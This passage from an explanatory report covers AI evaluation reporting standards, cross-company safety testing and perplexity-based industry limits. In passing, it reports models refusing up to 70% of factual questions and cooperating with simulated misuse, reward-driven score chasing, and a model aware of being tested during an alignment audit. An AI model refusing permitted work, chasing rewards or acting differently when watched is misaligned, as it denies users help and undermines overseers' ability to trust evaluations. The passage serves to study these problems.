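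| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the test has |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | Error margins and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the test, and who they were |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so a typical test has to meet 22 or 23 of them. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

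The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, a co-author, and then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They also had five people grade two recent model reports to see whether different readers would reach similar scores, and clarified the wording afterwards.

STREAM includes sample text for each criterion. In one sample, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be weak evidence of that skill and would call for more tests. A cutoff like this would make Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.2 easier to interpret, although the first version of STREAM offers only preliminary guidance for studies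 of how much a model helps people.

A developer can keep dangerous details secret and still get full credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms what it saw. But information in a separate document doesn't count, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. This would rule out the common practice of spreading test conditions across a launch post, a system card and a benchmark's original paper.

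STREAM grades reports, not the tests they describe, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear account of a poor test. Two reports could also earn full marks even though their test results can't be compared. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The new version is harder and more realistic, but its scores mean something different from other companies' scores on the original. If a report fully describes such a change, readers can tell that the scores aren't comparable, but they still have no valid way to compare them.

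McCaslin and colleagues write that model reports often leave out basic details about methods. Launch posts have similar gaps, and OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra would do badly on STREAM's criteria for model performance.

#### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on reporting problems and designed a short form for reporting a model's results on AI tests in general. The form lists the languages tested, the metric and prompting method for each score, and any outside risk assessments. They want developers to put it wherever people obtain the model, along with a procedure for disputing its claims.

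The researchers tried to fill in the form for three models using public documents. Alibaba announced that Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 119 languages, but they could confirm tests in only 63. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they couldn't determine the metric or prompting method used for any score. The Allen Institute for AI published much more about its OLMo 2 model, but it reported safety as a single average over six datasets, which could hide a bad result on one of them.

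The mathematics scores on the three forms show how little a common format does by itself.

| Model | Test | Score | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B, Instruct) | MATH | 32.5 | Four worked examples |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500, a subset of MATH | 84.8 | Unknown |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | MATH | 89.7 | Unknown |

The form helps readers see at a glance that these scores don't support a precise ranking, but it can also mislead. Dhar and colleagues entered scores with unknown prompting in a column for "alternative prompting", so a reader may think the developer used a special method when nobody outside the company knows what it used. They call the format preliminary and say its usefulness still has to be shown.

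*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working database instead of a form. The database combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and facts about models, and it traces each score through up to five levels. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the accuracy that one outside tester measured on MATH-500. It also flags missing settings and conflicting results.

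The researchers applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. These figures may somewhat understate what developers disclose, because the database might miss settings that a company mentions in a footnote. But readers who get scores from databases and leaderboards won't see those footnotes either.

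There is little public evidence that large developers have adopted STREAM or either kind of card. Reuel and colleagues blame the extra work, since a company that already writes a long system card has to enter the same facts again in another form. Their database avoids this problem by collecting results that 30 organizations have already contributed. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has had much more success with the checklist for reproducible research it introduced in 2019. Researchers have a strong reason to complete the checklist because they want the conference to accept their papers, whereas an AI company can release a model without anyone's approval.

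### Which tests developers run

Even perfect reports are hard to compare if every company runs different tests. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database had results from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Testers therefore have to agree on a test's version, settings and grading as well as its name.

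In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their findings in August.

The exchange produced results that neither company would likely have chosen to advertise. On OpenAI's factual questions, which the models had to answer without searching the web, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but made more false statements. Which behavior is better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better on most of its alignment tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated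 misuse.

Neither company presented the exchange as a strict ranking, since each knew its own models much better than its rival's. A tester who doesn't know which settings suit a model can badly underestimate it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one piece of software and 99.9% on the same games with another. The exchange was also a one-time pilot between two willing companies, so it doesn't show what a company would do if it expected to look bad.

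A more ambitious proposal is for every developer to run every developer's tests on its own models and publish all the results. If five developers contributed ten tests each, every model would have 50 results, 40 of them from other developers' tests. A developer that had tuned its model to its own ten tests would probably do worse on the other 40. Developers also couldn't omit a bad result unnoticed, because everyone would know the full list of tests.

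However, a company that shares a test with its rivals lets them train on it, deliberately or by accident. A company may also refuse to share biological questions. And a company that runs a rival's test for dangerous abilities on its own model can still make the model look safer by testing it halfheartedly. If companies test each other's models instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, the questions can stay secret and the tester has less reason to be halfhearted, but the tester is again unfamiliar with the model's settings. An independent tester that receives both the secret questions and the developer's recommended settings could avoid most of these problems.

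#### The life of a shared benchmark

For several years, developers routinely reported scores on the same test, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects released in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. Developers then stopped reporting MMLU, presumably because scores had stopped improving.

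The test clearly showed the jump of more than 40 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It was much worse at separating GPT-4o from GPT-4.1, whose scores differ by 1.5 points, far less than the share of faulty questions. A model could score 98% only by reproducing wrong answers from the key, which would suggest that it had seen them in training. Companies that agree on a test therefore also have to agree on when to replace it. Otherwise, each company will switch when its own scores stop looking impressive, and readers will lose the comparison just as the leading models become hard to tell apart.

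### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that would not lose its usefulness this way. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The measure applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, before further training turns it into an assistant.

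Suppose a model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to four correct tokens in a row. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of its inverse, 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. With natural logarithms, the two models have losses of 1.39 and 0.69.

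Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's internal code. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

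OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI better. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify what progress in monitoring is required, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor models.

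#### Different units

Losses from different companies are not directly comparable, as Pachocki acknowledges, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 400-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, so the second looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both.

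That correction is easy, but companies also measure loss on different texts. OpenAI used its own code, which outsiders don't have, so they can't repeat the measurement. A rival's model might also predict that code poorly just because OpenAI's programmers have unusual habits. A public text would solve this problem only if no developer had trained on it, so companies would need to keep choosing new texts.

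Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures. They run from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that the companies use different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The gap between Claude Fable 5.2's 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 therefore does not show that Anthropic is far ahead.

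#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He mainly objects that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. The table uses figures reported by 机器之心 to show the losses OpenAI published next to scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

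| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had a loss of 0.279, but their ability scores were 130 and 140.5. METR also found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times as fast since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in ability scores. So nobody can convert a loss into an ability score at a fixed rate.

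Kaplan also argues that developers could easily manipulate loss once limits were based on it. They could change the final phase of pretraining, or measure loss on text formatted differently from the training data, and the model would look weaker without becoming a worse product. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a bad figure does the developer almost no harm. Understating an ability score is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse model or lie about the one it has. In Kartik's terms, loss has a much lower lying cost. A developer that exaggerates its model's ability to customers would want to understate it to the body enforcing a limit, so a measure used for both purposes is harder to manipulate in either direction.

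Another objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which misaligned behavior declined from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He partly concedes that this evidence is weak, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested.

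The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add ability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants to track how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

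Combined ability scores can also be hard to compare. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public ones. Fable's 3-point lead may therefore come partly from this difference in settings.

SB 53 uses another measure, the amount of computing used in training. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, fell below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Better training methods have weakened the link between computing power and ability. Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10^25.

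### Reports against a private standard

Even if the industry agrees on common standards, developers will keep internal ones that outsiders can't see, such as OpenAI's code or Anthropic's overall judgment of risk. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) studies when reports tied to such a standard inform readers. In this model, a sender knows the truth and has a private anchor, such as an internal score. The further its report is from the anchor, the larger the sender's penalty. In Kartik's model, the penalty depends instead on the report's distance from the truth.

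A developer that doesn't give an anchored report can describe its model freely, but such a description is cheap talk, so readers can believe only broad grades. To compare the two options on the previous section's scale from 0 to 100, suppose a developer's internal score is typically 15 points away from a model's true quality, and the developer has to report that score exactly.

| Extra points the developer wants | Readers' typical error with free description | Readers' typical error with the internal score |
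|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 18 points | 15 points |
| 25 or more | 29 points | 15 points |

Free description is better than the internal score when the developer and its audience want nearly the same thing, because the developer can use everything it knows, including that its own test was flawed. The internal score is better when the developer has a strong reason to exaggerate. Bertomeu proves the first result for a broad class of cases and finds that combining the two can be better when the conflict of interest is moderate. In the combination, the sender gives a verbal grade and then a number within that grade. When the conflict is very small, the combination is slightly worse than words alone, because adding the number makes the higher grade more tempting, so the grades have to be coarser.

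For AI, this suggests describing a model's weaknesses in words and comparing it with rivals in numbers. A developer and a hospital both want to avoid a fatal error, so the hospital may learn more from a frank account of the model's weaknesses than from a score. When the developer compares its model with a rival's, its interests are very different from the reader's, so even a noisy internal score is more informative than "most intelligent".

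Bertomeu also finds that stricter enforcement of a private standard can leave readers knowing less. In one version of the model, true quality and the error in the internal score follow bell curves of the same width. If the developer must report the score exactly, half of the readers' original uncertainty (measured as variance) remains, because the report contains all of the score's errors. If departing from the score hurts the developer as much as an equally large error in readers' beliefs, only 28% remains. If it hurts a tenth as much, about 1% remains. The developer then inflates its reports a great deal, but it inflates them more for better AI models, so readers can infer true quality from the reports.

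That conclusion depends on readers knowing exactly how strong the developer's incentives are. In the last case, if the developer wants readers to overrate its model by a quarter of a standard deviation, it will on average report 2.3 standard deviations above its internal score. A reader who didn't know how much to subtract would badly misjudge the model. Few readers of AI claims know this, so weak enforcement would be a poor policy for the industry. Making the internal standard more accurate and having all developers use the same one would be safer. Bertomeu describes a reporting standard as a way to give senders a common internal language as well as to discourage falsehood.

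### What one developer can adopt

A developer can use STREAM's three-page template for its chemical and biological tests without asking anyone, and most of the questions also suit tests of cybersecurity or AI research. It can state the exact version, metric and settings next to every score and send the same record to a public database, so that people who copy the score can copy the test conditions with it. It can also run each important test twice, once with the benchmark's standard settings for readers who want to compare models, and once with its own settings for customers.

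A developer can also run its rivals' public tests, if it publishes the list of tests beforehand and reports every result. If it reports loss on its private data, it could also report loss per character on a new public text. Anyone could then calculate this for models with downloadable weights, though not for a rival's closed model.

These steps let others make a comparison only if rivals also publish their own figures, which they sometimes do. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Kaplan released Anthropic's 12 days later, writing that he was "responding in kind".
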